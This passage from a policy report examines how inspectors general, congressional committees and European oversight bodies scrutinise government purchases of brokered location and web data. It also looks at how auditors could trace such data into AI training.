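Most of what inspectors general and other overseers have published concerns civilian agencies: immigration officers, tax investigators and the FBI. None of those inquiries examined the training of military AI, but they are the best public evidence of how well agencies control the personal data they buy.

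### Who can look inside

Four kinds of overseer have some power to inspect purchases of personal data.

| Overseer | Can see | Can order | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Nearly all the agency's records, and company documents by subpoena | Nothing, only recommend | Unclassified reports |
| Agency privacy officer | Purchases and projects that staff submit for review | Little, though some can withhold a required approval | Privacy assessments and periodic reports |
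| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records of counter-terrorism programmes, including classified ones | Nothing, only recommend | Unclassified reports |
| Intelligence and armed services committees | Budgets, classified briefings and subpoenaed records | Spending limits and new laws, if Congress passes them | Hearings and reports, but rarely classified details |

An inspector general audits a department from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The Defense Department, the intelligence community as a whole, DIA and NSA each have one, and any of them could demand a broker's delivery records. However, the defense secretary can stop an audit that touches intelligence or operational plans, and the director of national intelligence has a similar power over the intelligence community's inspector general. Either must give Congress the reasons for stopping an audit. Presidents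 can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

Privacy officers work inside the agency, so they can object before it signs a contract. But they depend on colleagues to tell them about the contract, and ODNI's framework lets an intelligence agency leave them out for operational security reasons.

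Congress gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, authority over what the government does to protect the country from terrorism. Phone location data that DIA bought to study a foreign army's supply routes might fall outside that authority.

Congressional committees have the most power of any overseer, but they also have the most trouble telling the public what they know. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the administration's total request for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion, but leaves the details to a classified annex. The annex's spending schedule would have the legal status of public law, and Congress could use it to fund purchases of brokered data or cut them off without outsiders knowing which.

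The Defense Department kept Senator Wyden from publishing its 2021 answers about internet records by marking them "Controlled Unclassified Information", a label that restricts access to unclassified material. According to Wyden (2022), the department refused to lift the label in August 2021 and again in May 2022, after his staff had found public contract notices for the same kind of data.

### The Homeland Security audit

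In October 2020 Wyden and three other senators asked Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to investigate Customs and Border Protection's purchases of phone location data. Cuffari's audit, which he published on 28 September 2023, also covered Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service. His auditors used the term "commercial telemetry data" for data that companies collect from mobile devices and sell, including where a device has been.

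The auditors found that all three agencies had bought and used such data without an approved privacy impact assessment. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires one before an agency develops or buys technology that handles identifiable personal information. Officials writing one must work out what data the technology will collect, why they need it, who will receive it and how they will protect it. In a later letter to Cuffari, Wyden (2026) recounted that ICE officials had argued the location data was anonymised and so was not personally identifiable.

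In that letter, Wyden and his co-signers wrote that the agencies had "violated federal law through their warrantless purchase and use of location data". The inspector general made a narrower finding, that the agencies had violated the law on privacy assessments and the department's own privacy policies. He did not decide whether they had needed warrants.

The auditors also found weak controls on employees' use of the data. Employees shared accounts and passwords for the tracking databases, so the logs could not show who had run a search under a shared account. Supervisors had never requested or reviewed the logs to look for abuse. In one case, an employee had used the data to track coworkers.

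Cuffari made eight recommendations. ICE ended its programme in 2023, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency no longer used commercial telemetry data. FedScoop also reported that the Secret Service had received no new requests for such services since December 2022. Customs and Border Protection stopped buying the data in 2023 but did not issue a privacy assessment until 12 August 2024, about a year later.

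In that assessment, Customs and Border Protection stated that its suppliers used only data providers that had verified people's consent to the sale of their location data. Five months later, the Federal Trade Commission finalised its order against Venntel, one of the brokers that had supplied the agency, over location data sold without consumers' consent. Wyden and his co-signers called the agency's statement false. At a minimum, the agency had relied, without enough checking, on assurances from companies with an interest in the sale.

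The eighth recommendation was for a department-wide policy on commercial telemetry data. DHS set up a working group on commercial data in 2022, but the group had issued no policy by April 2023. *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* (2026), an online guide, reports that the official tracker still listed the recommendation as open on 9 September 2026, and adds that DHS may have other safeguards.

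By then ICE had reportedly started buying again. Wyden and more than 70 other members of Congress asked Cuffari for a second investigation on 3 March 2026, citing press reports that a 2025 contract with Penlink included Webloc, which the purchase order itself does not list. The members asked four things:

- whether DHS agencies were buying illegally obtained location data, and why no policy prevented it;
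- whether officers had used the data to investigate protesters or people monitoring immigration raids;
- whether the agencies audited their employees' searches, and what the audits had found;
- why DHS still had no policy.

ICE agreed to brief Wyden's office on 10 February but cancelled the day before without giving a reason. On 2 March, Cuffari told Congress that DHS had "systematically obstructed the work" of his office, according to a letter from Welch and Blumenthal (2026) about the department's advertising contracts. The letter did not connect the obstruction to location data, but an inspector general can do little except report it when his department withholds records. It is unclear whether Cuffari opened the second investigation.

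A military inspector general could not simply repeat this audit, because the E-Government Act exempts national security systems from its requirement for privacy assessments. DIA could buy the same data for an intelligence system without writing an assessment. The auditor would have to judge the purchase by the defence manual and ODNI's framework, which both leave more to the agency's discretion.

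### The tax agency's legal reasoning

Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used Venntel on a much smaller scale. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in a letter to Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren that the investigators had bought a one-year licence for a single user, starting in September 2017, for $19,872 (TIGTA, 2021). One field office of the Cyber Crimes Unit used it a few times, the last in March 2018.

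The inspector general, J. Russell George, found no evidence that the IRS had used the Venntel database widely. He relied partly on the investigators' own account because the IRS had kept no log of who used it. His staff read the files of the two cases in which agents had used Venntel, including interview notes and bank reports, and found no mention of phone tracking, so a defendant reading those files would not have learned of it. The staff also checked nineteen other online subscriptions that the investigators used for open-source work. Eight had contract terms broad enough to cover phone location data, although none mentioned it, and officials said they were not using any tool similar to Venntel.

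George also questioned why the IRS thought it needed no warrant. Officials argued that phone users had volunteered their locations by giving apps permission, and that *Carpenter* concerned only cell-tower records. He replied that the Supreme Court had rejected the first argument when the government made it about cell-tower records, because people cannot really do without phones. He warned that courts might apply that logic to app data, particularly if the government could link a phone's code to its owner. Five years later, the majority in *Chatrie* took much the same view of app permissions.

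The agency's lawyers had never put their approval of the purchase in writing. George recommended that the IRS Chief Counsel's office periodically review the investigators' use of phone data. The investigators had previously asked local lawyers whether tracking tools required a warrant, but they agreed that a national office would decide this for any new tool. They also told him they had stopped using phone data because it had not helped their investigations.

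### The FBI and the oversight board

In 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board released a staff report on the FBI's use of open-source information. As quoted by Interface, the staff confirmed that the FBI "does not purchase real time continuous location information". That statement addresses live tracking but does not rule out buying historical data, such as a file of where a particular device went last month.

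The staff also described several commercial search tools and the FBI's rules for using them. Employees may type search terms directly into these tools instead of visiting many websites one by one. Interface notes that the staff gave no information about the bureau's use of Clearview AI, Babel Street or ZeroFox, a company that monitors social media for threats. Clearview AI and Babel Street were already the subject of public disputes, the first over scraped images of faces and the second over purchased location data.

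The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed three members and left only one. The board needs three members to vote to adopt findings or open a major inquiry, though its staff can still do some work. Two of the dismissed members sued. In May 2025 a trial judge ruled their removal unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

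After the FBI's director told the Senate in March 2026 that the bureau bought commercial data, FedScoop asked whether anyone audited the purchases to prevent misuse. The bureau did not answer directly.

### Requests about military purchases

In September 2022 Wyden asked the inspectors general of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments to investigate purchases of records about Americans' web use. He had evidence of several military buyers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, had spent more than $2 million on access to netflow. DIA had bought data from the Domain Name System, the directory computers use to turn a website's name into an address. This data can show which site someone looked up, which netflow often can't.

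A whistleblower had also told Wyden's office about the Naval Criminal Investigative Service's purchases of data through Augury, a subscription from the broker Team Cymru that draws on more than 550 collection points worldwide. Contract records list netflow, web addresses people had opened, cookie data, and captured email traffic. The email traffic can include the contents of messages, so buying it is hard to defend by comparison with the list of dialled numbers in *Smith*. The seller, a company with the same address as Team Cymru, also had contracts with the Army, US Cyber Command, the FBI and the Secret Service.

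The whistleblower had complained to superiors, DIA and the Defense Department's inspector general, who passed the complaint to the Navy's inspector general. Neither inspector general appears to have published any findings. Under Secretary Moultrie confirmed in a 2023 letter that the Defense Department's inspector general had not reviewed the purchases.

A newer request concerns the danger to troops. On 4 September 2026, Wyden and Harrigan (2026) wrote to Platte Moring, the department's current inspector general, to ask why brokers could still sell locations recorded at military sites. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command had confirmed that they disable advertising IDs on government devices, although the Air Force had done so only in late July. The lawmakers suggested that some parts of the department had not actually disabled the IDs, that brokers could follow phones by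 other means, or that the data came from personal phones carried onto bases.

They asked Moring to test this by looking for phones at American bases in the location datasets that the department and other agencies had already bought. He would first have to find out which datasets exist and who holds them, and that information would also help anyone investigating privacy or AI training. They did not ask him to examine whether the department should have bought the data or what else it had done with it. They wanted a reply by 2 October, and none appears to be public.

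The Government Accountability Office's *National Security Space*, published in August 2026, reviews the department's use of commercial data and services for space operations, not its purchases of personal records.

The public record on intelligence audits is harder to interpret. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) from the intelligence community's inspector general (IC OIG) is an unclassified account of the office's work from October 2025 to March 2026. The intelligence agencies' inspectors general can also send classified findings to the intelligence committees without publishing them. The lack of a public audit is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has examined the purchases, but it does mean outsiders cannot check the agencies' assurances.

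### The case for mandatory disclosure

According to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023), the panel found that the intelligence community did not know how much commercial data it was collecting or what it was doing with it.

In January 2024 Wyden asked the director of national intelligence to require each agency to list the personal data about Americans that it had bought, check whether each source met the Federal Trade Commission's standards for lawful sales, and promptly delete data from sources that did not. To check a source, an agency would have to find out how the broker got the data.

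ODNI's September 2026 public report was a partial answer. Sherman argues that Congress should also require federal law enforcement agencies to disclose what data they buy and how they use it. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, told FedScoop that the public was "in a kind of black hole". An executive at a privacy software company told the site that the federal government has no central ledger of the spending.

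Publicity about a contract has sometimes had quick results. According to Senator Wyden's office (2026), the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives cancelled its Webloc contract in June, within days of pressure from members of Congress who had learned about it.

Agencies have a reasonable objection to listing everything they buy. A foreign officer who learns that DIA buys data from a particular app can delete the app, and a broker might lose suppliers once app developers see its name beside an intelligence agency's. These risks are a good reason to withhold the details of some foreign purchases. They are a weaker reason to withhold information about products like Augury, whose name, features and buyers were already in public contract records, or totals such as the number of Americans in a file.

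Totals would be more useful to Congress than to a person who wanted to sue. To show that the data included their phone, that person would need to know at least the vendor and the dates, and probably the apps that supplied the data. A legal duty would also be more secure than ODNI's current practice, which depends on a policy that the director can change.

### What no published review has asked about training

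None of these published inquiries appears to have examined whether an agency trained a model on the data it bought. The tax investigators had one login to a search tool, which would have been a poor source of training data. In March 2026, members of Congress asked Cuffari about searches, audits and policy. To examine training, an auditor would need to find out what data went into a model, who approved its use, and whether the agency could remove it.

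To find out whether a broker's data was used to train a model, an auditor could start with the broker's invoice and delivery record and trace the file through the agency. Engineers can compute a file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint of the broker's file matches one in the list of files used in a training run, the data went into the model. But engineers usually clean and merge data first, which changes the fingerprint, so the auditor would also need a record of each change. The IRS did not keep a log even for one user of one database. If an agency were as careless about training records, an auditor might have nothing to trace.

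Analysts' reports would also be little help in identifying the data used to train a model. TIGTA's staff found no trace of Venntel in the files of cases where agents had used it, and an analyst who relies on a model's prediction might not know which data engineers used to train it.

DIA might buy its file of 10 million phones to study supply routes, and an engineer might use it a year later to train a model that predicts where people will go next. Under the interim guidance, if it still applies, the agency must determine that the training complies with its rules before it begins. An auditor would therefore look for a signed decision that predates the first training run and covers both the original purpose and the new one. Late review, as with Customs and Border Protection's privacy assessment, would be harder to correct for training than for a search tool, because an agency can still stop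 the searches, but a trained model has already learned from the data.

Removal would matter if an agency carried out the deletions that Wyden requested in 2024. If the agency found that a broker had collected 7F3A's rows without consent, and it erased the whole file, the auditor would need a list of every model trained on that file, including copies at other agencies, and evidence that the engineers had retrained or discarded each one.

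Inspectors general and the intelligence committees already have the authority to request these records. An auditor could compare the agencies' annual reports to ODNI with the model registry that ODNI's 2025 directive calls for, looking first for any dataset that an agency declared for one use but its engineers used to train a model for another.

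## How Britain and other European countries regulate the same practice

In Britain, an intelligence service that wants to keep a large file of personal data generally needs a judge's approval, whether it bought the file or copied it from the web, and even if it wants the file only to train a model. American intelligence agencies need no such approval. The British services complained that the rule was slowing their work on AI, and Parliament relaxed it in 2024.

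### Warrants for bulk personal datasets

Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's main surveillance law, covers *bulk personal datasets*, which are electronic files about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services and are unlikely to become so. Examples include a broker's file of 10 million phone histories and a large copy of the open web, whose pages name many people.

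Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies to MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence) and GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to NSA). They need a warrant to keep or examine a dataset, but Part 7 doesn't restrict how they acquire it. A government minister must find the warrant necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve it. Officials call this two-stage approval the double lock.

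One warrant can cover a whole class of similar datasets. A dataset needs its own warrant if it contains health records or certain private information, or if much of it is sensitive personal data. Staff therefore have to find out what is in a dataset before applying for a warrant, which is hard if it consists of billions of web pages in several languages.

### The complaint about training

In 2023 the government asked David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, to review its proposals for changing the act. His *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) gave the fullest official account of British intelligence services training models on personal data. GCHQ researchers used bulk personal datasets to build a model that searches for key words in English and a foreign language at once, then ran it on material collected under warrant. MI5 told Anderson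 that such datasets could help train software to spot firearms in pictures. He did not say whether the services had bought any of this data.

Anderson found that MI5 had typically taken more than three months from identifying a dataset to getting a new warrant for it. That is a long wait for engineers, who often try a training set, find it inadequate and replace it. Companies working with the services could use the same public data immediately. The services told him that the delays could leave them with too little training data, and that new data scientists were baffled at having to spend months getting warrants for standard open-source material.

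The services complained less about the double lock, which they called "reasonably efficient", than about searching each dataset for sensitive material beforehand and following the storage and record-keeping rules afterwards. MI5 also hoped to halve the delay by simplifying its own procedures. The judges were not the main cause of the delay, and this evidence supports cutting paperwork much more strongly than removing the judge. Anderson came to a similar view. The services had proposed letting a senior manager approve the least sensitive datasets internally, but he accepted a lighter regime only if a Judicial Commissioner still had to agree that a dataset belonged in it.

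The review also shows that the armed forces fall outside these rules. Intelligence officers sometimes work abroad beside Ministry of Defence staff. If the ministry had lawfully acquired a dataset, the officers could not move it to their own terminal in the same room without a warrant, because Part 7 applied to them but not to the ministry. A military unit that trained a model on bought location data would have to follow data protection law, but it would not need double-lock approval.

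### The lighter regime

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added Part 7A, which took effect on 14 October 2024. It covers datasets in which the people concerned could have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Anderson reported that MI5 and MI6 expected about 20 per cent of their holdings to qualify, and GCHQ about 8 per cent.

Officials must consider all the circumstances, including five listed factors. The table shows how these factors apply to an archive of news articles and to a company's customer records that a hacker posted online.

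| Factor | News archive | Leaked customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the data | Mostly public events, with some private details | Names, addresses and purchases |
| Whether the people published it or consented | Sometimes, as in interviews | No |
| Whether an editor or other professional controlled publication | Yes | No |
| How widely known it is | Widely | Often only to people who look for stolen data |
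| How far others have already used it publicly | Heavily | Perhaps only by criminals |

The news archive would almost certainly qualify, and Anderson listed news articles first among his straightforward examples. An archive contains the names of crime victims and of people who want the public to forget an old scandal, but the other factors would probably outweigh this.

The leaked records should not qualify for the lighter treatment. Anderson discussed a similar case because early talks had considered letting a dataset qualify if it met any one criterion, which could have included stolen records merely because they were online. The act instead requires officials to weigh the factors together. An intelligence service could still train on the leaked records if a minister and a judge approved a full Part 7 warrant.

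A broker's location file should fail for similar reasons, since the phones' owners did not publish their movements. British law therefore takes the opposite approach to the US defence manual, which counts the same file as public.

The head of the service, or an official acting for them, grants the authorisation for a qualifying dataset. It lasts twelve months and can be renewed. Whoever grants it must consider the authorisation necessary for the service's work and proportionate. The Judicial Commissioner reviews only whether the dataset meets the privacy test, so no judge considers whether the service needs to train the model. In an urgent case the service can start work at once, and the commissioner must decide within three working days.

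A service can also ask a Judicial Commissioner to approve a whole category of datasets, such as news archives, and then add datasets of that kind without returning to the commissioner. Anderson had recommended that a minister authorise each category and that the services notify a commissioner of every dataset they added. Parliament gave the power to authorise categories to the heads of the services and did not require the notifications. Ministers instead receive a yearly report from each service and must report on the categories to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

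The act does not mention trained models. If officers discover that part of a dataset is more private than they thought, they must stop using that part, and they need a full warrant to keep it. But anything they did earlier under the authorisation remains lawful, so a model already trained on the private part could apparently stay in use, although a commissioner could raise the matter later.

### Whether training makes data less private

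The government's draft code of practice suggested that a service's purpose in using data could affect the privacy test, and gave building and testing machine learning models as an example. On that view, the same file might qualify for the lighter regime when used for training, even if it would not when used for searches about individuals.

The commissioner who oversees the services did not fully accept this. In IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), his office agreed that the purpose was relevant, but wrote that training did not necessarily point to a low expectation of privacy. Depending on what the model was for, "it might actually suggest the contrary". For example, a model trained on forum posts to translate slang does little to the people who wrote them, but a model trained on the same posts to guess who wrote an anonymous post could expose them.

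The services had shown IPCO some draft categories shortly before the regime began, and IPCO had raised concerns about their definitions. It warned that a Judicial Commissioner would have to be satisfied that any category for model training had suitable limits.

### Data that stays with a company

Until April 2025, British intelligence services needed no bulk dataset warrant to search a file that remained on someone else's computers. Part 7B, added by the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, closed much of that gap by requiring one. A minister must personally decide to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate, a fuller check than under Part 7A. The warrant lasts twelve months and can cover datasets that do not yet exist.

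Part 7B applies only if the service has arranged its access directly with the company and the same access is not generally available. Locate X would probably meet the second condition, because commercial clients reportedly cannot buy it, but a subscription that any business could buy probably would not.

Interface points to another gap. Under the code of practice, the regime does not apply if the company's own employee examines the data and reports back. A company might similarly train a model on its own location data and let a service use only the finished model, an arrangement the act does not address.

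These searches are also difficult to check. IPCO noted that a service may know little about what a company's dataset contains, and that auditing access could be technically impossible. Like the US Space Force, the services also have reason not to leave a vendor a log of their searches, and the warrant does not resolve the conflict between keeping searches secret and checking them.

### Figures and objections

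The public figures give little information about how the services use the new powers. IPCO authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, but that total covers many kinds of surveillance across some 600 public bodies. Part 7A was in force for only eleven weeks of that year, and Part 7B was not yet in force. IPCO's report on 2025, due at the end of 2026, will be the first to cover a full year of the lighter regime. Anderson learned that neither ministers nor judges had ever refused to renew a bulk dataset warrant. This could mean the services apply only when they have a good case, or that ministers and judges review applications leniently.

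The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International told Anderson that even the old safeguards were inadequate. Privacy International (2023) also disputed the claim that technology had made the 2016 act outdated, pointing out that an earlier report by Anderson had discussed big data and machine learning before Parliament passed the act. Anderson conceded that people had predicted most of the trends, but thought their speed and scale still mattered. He was right that these predictions don't settle the question, because a rule can prove clumsy even if the people who wrote it expected the technology.

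The stronger objection is that harmless-looking data can become revealing when software combines it with other data. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the act, made a similar point when it noted that most data about human activity can in theory be traced to real people. It concluded that Part 7 now covered too many datasets, while critics think more datasets need protection. Lermen and colleagues' experiments, which used language models to identify forum users, support the critics. People may have little expectation of privacy in a single post but a much greater one in what a model can infer from all their posts.

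Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* argues that the draft codes leave room for arbitrary decisions and that the regime may breach the right to privacy. The government replies, in Police Professional's *‘Urgent changes’ to Investigatory Powers Act receive Royal Assent*, that the services need "greater agility and speed" and that the act strengthens safeguards. The claim about safeguards is fair for Part 7B, which requires a warrant where none was needed before, but harder to defend for Part 7A, which was meant to reduce safeguards.

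### What European Union law leaves out

The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and its two main laws on data and AI follow that division. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, which include national security. This exemption applies to intelligence services but not to the companies that sell them data, so a broker in Germany still needs a lawful basis to collect and sell location data. One overseer told Interface that the GDPR might also apply to companies that handle data for an intelligence service, if they counted as "processors" acting on the service's instructions, but doubted that brokers would count.

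The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. Its ban on AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview AI's does, therefore does not cover a system made only for an army. The act would apply if the army lent the system to the police to investigate ordinary crimes. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data, so the public may learn a little about a commercial model that an army later adapts.

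The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and Norway as well as the EU's members, has no such exclusion. It allows a state to interfere with private life only if the law provides a clear enough basis. European overseers tend to ask whether anything permits a purchase, while the argument in the United States is mostly about whether anything forbids it.

### The Netherlands

Dutch law puts the military intelligence service, MIVD, under the same rules as its civilian counterpart, AIVD. In 2018 and 2024, their oversight committee, CTIVD, reported on their use of commercially acquired data. According to Interface, the reports show a marked increase in the services' reliance on such data, and both criticise how the services applied the law. The 2024 report describes several bulk datasets, most with tens of millions of entries, that came mainly from the internal systems of companies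 and institutions, so leaked customer records are a realistic case for testing the British rules.

The services could acquire such data under four legal powers, including collecting it from public sources and getting it from an informant or an agent. None of these requires approval from an independent body, although hacking does.

The Dutch government has done more to regulate what happens to data after acquisition. Since 2020 a temporary regulation has applied the principle "bulk is bulk", which means a dataset's safeguards depend on what it reveals about people rather than how a service obtained it. Officials assign each dataset to one of three levels and notify CTIVD. At the lowest level, any analyst whose task requires the data can use it, and the service must consider deleting it every 36 months. At the highest level, access must be tied to a specific investigation, and the service must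 consider deletion every 12 months. An engineer might therefore struggle to get the most sensitive data to train a general model.

A Dutch law that took effect in July 2024 lets the intelligence services keep datasets obtained through certain intrusive powers for longer than the usual 18 months, with a minister's permission. The oversight committee, CTIVD, can overrule the minister and order the service to destroy the data. This power is stronger than any American inspector general's, but CTIVD cannot use it to stop a purchase. CTIVD still wants a clear legal basis for acquiring commercial data, and the government is rewriting the intelligence law.

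### Norway and Germany

Norway's foreign intelligence service is part of the country's armed forces, so its data purchases are the closest European parallel to DIA's. Parliament's oversight body, the EOS Committee, has reported more than once that the service was buying metadata (data about communications, without their contents) from companies. The committee found no clear legal basis for this and concluded that it was unlawful under the current rules. The Ministry of Defence answered that these purchases now follow the same procedures as openly available information. This approach resembles the American one, and the committee has publicly disagreed with it.

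German officials have disclosed much less. In 2023 the government explained that a provision on sharing public information also applied to data from purchased advertising databases, which suggests that at least one service has bought such a database. The parliament's research service later examined three provisions that might allow intelligence services to make these purchases and found none clearly sufficient.

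Its reasoning also counts against Orin Kerr's comparison of a company that holds someone's records to a housemate who can let the police in. The German researchers concluded that a broker's willingness to sell does not make a purchase less intrusive, because the broker took no part in the communications that produced the data. They added that the buyer cannot check how the broker got the data, and that unlawful collection could make the purchase disproportionate.

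Germany's data protection commissioner reported in May 2026 that the foreign intelligence service, BND, was processing large volumes of data, including data about many Germans, without a sound legal basis. Interface thinks the data was very likely commercial, but the commissioner did not identify it.

### What overseers told Interface

Interface asked intelligence oversight bodies how well they could check data purchases. It sent them a questionnaire and, in May 2025, held a workshop with representatives of twelve bodies from nine European democracies, Canada and the United States. Ten delegations replied in writing.

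All but one delegation said that no one had to notify them before a service signed a contract for commercial data, and none could block such a contract. Only two countries required approval from a body outside the executive. Nine delegations could see logs of how services used the data, directly or on request, but one said it had no software to analyse them. Seven had the authority to inspect how services shared commercial data with other agencies, yet no delegation reported having done so. Two could order a service to delete a dataset.

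The answers are those of individual practitioners, not the official positions of their institutions. Interface promised them anonymity, so readers cannot match most answers to countries, and several delegations skipped questions. Half the written replies indicated that purchases needed prior authorisation, but the figure fell to two countries after Interface clarified at the workshop that it meant authorisation by an independent body. The sampled countries also have relatively developed oversight, so the results may overstate the strength of oversight in democracies generally. The published findings do not cover whether any of these institutions had inspected a model trained on the data.
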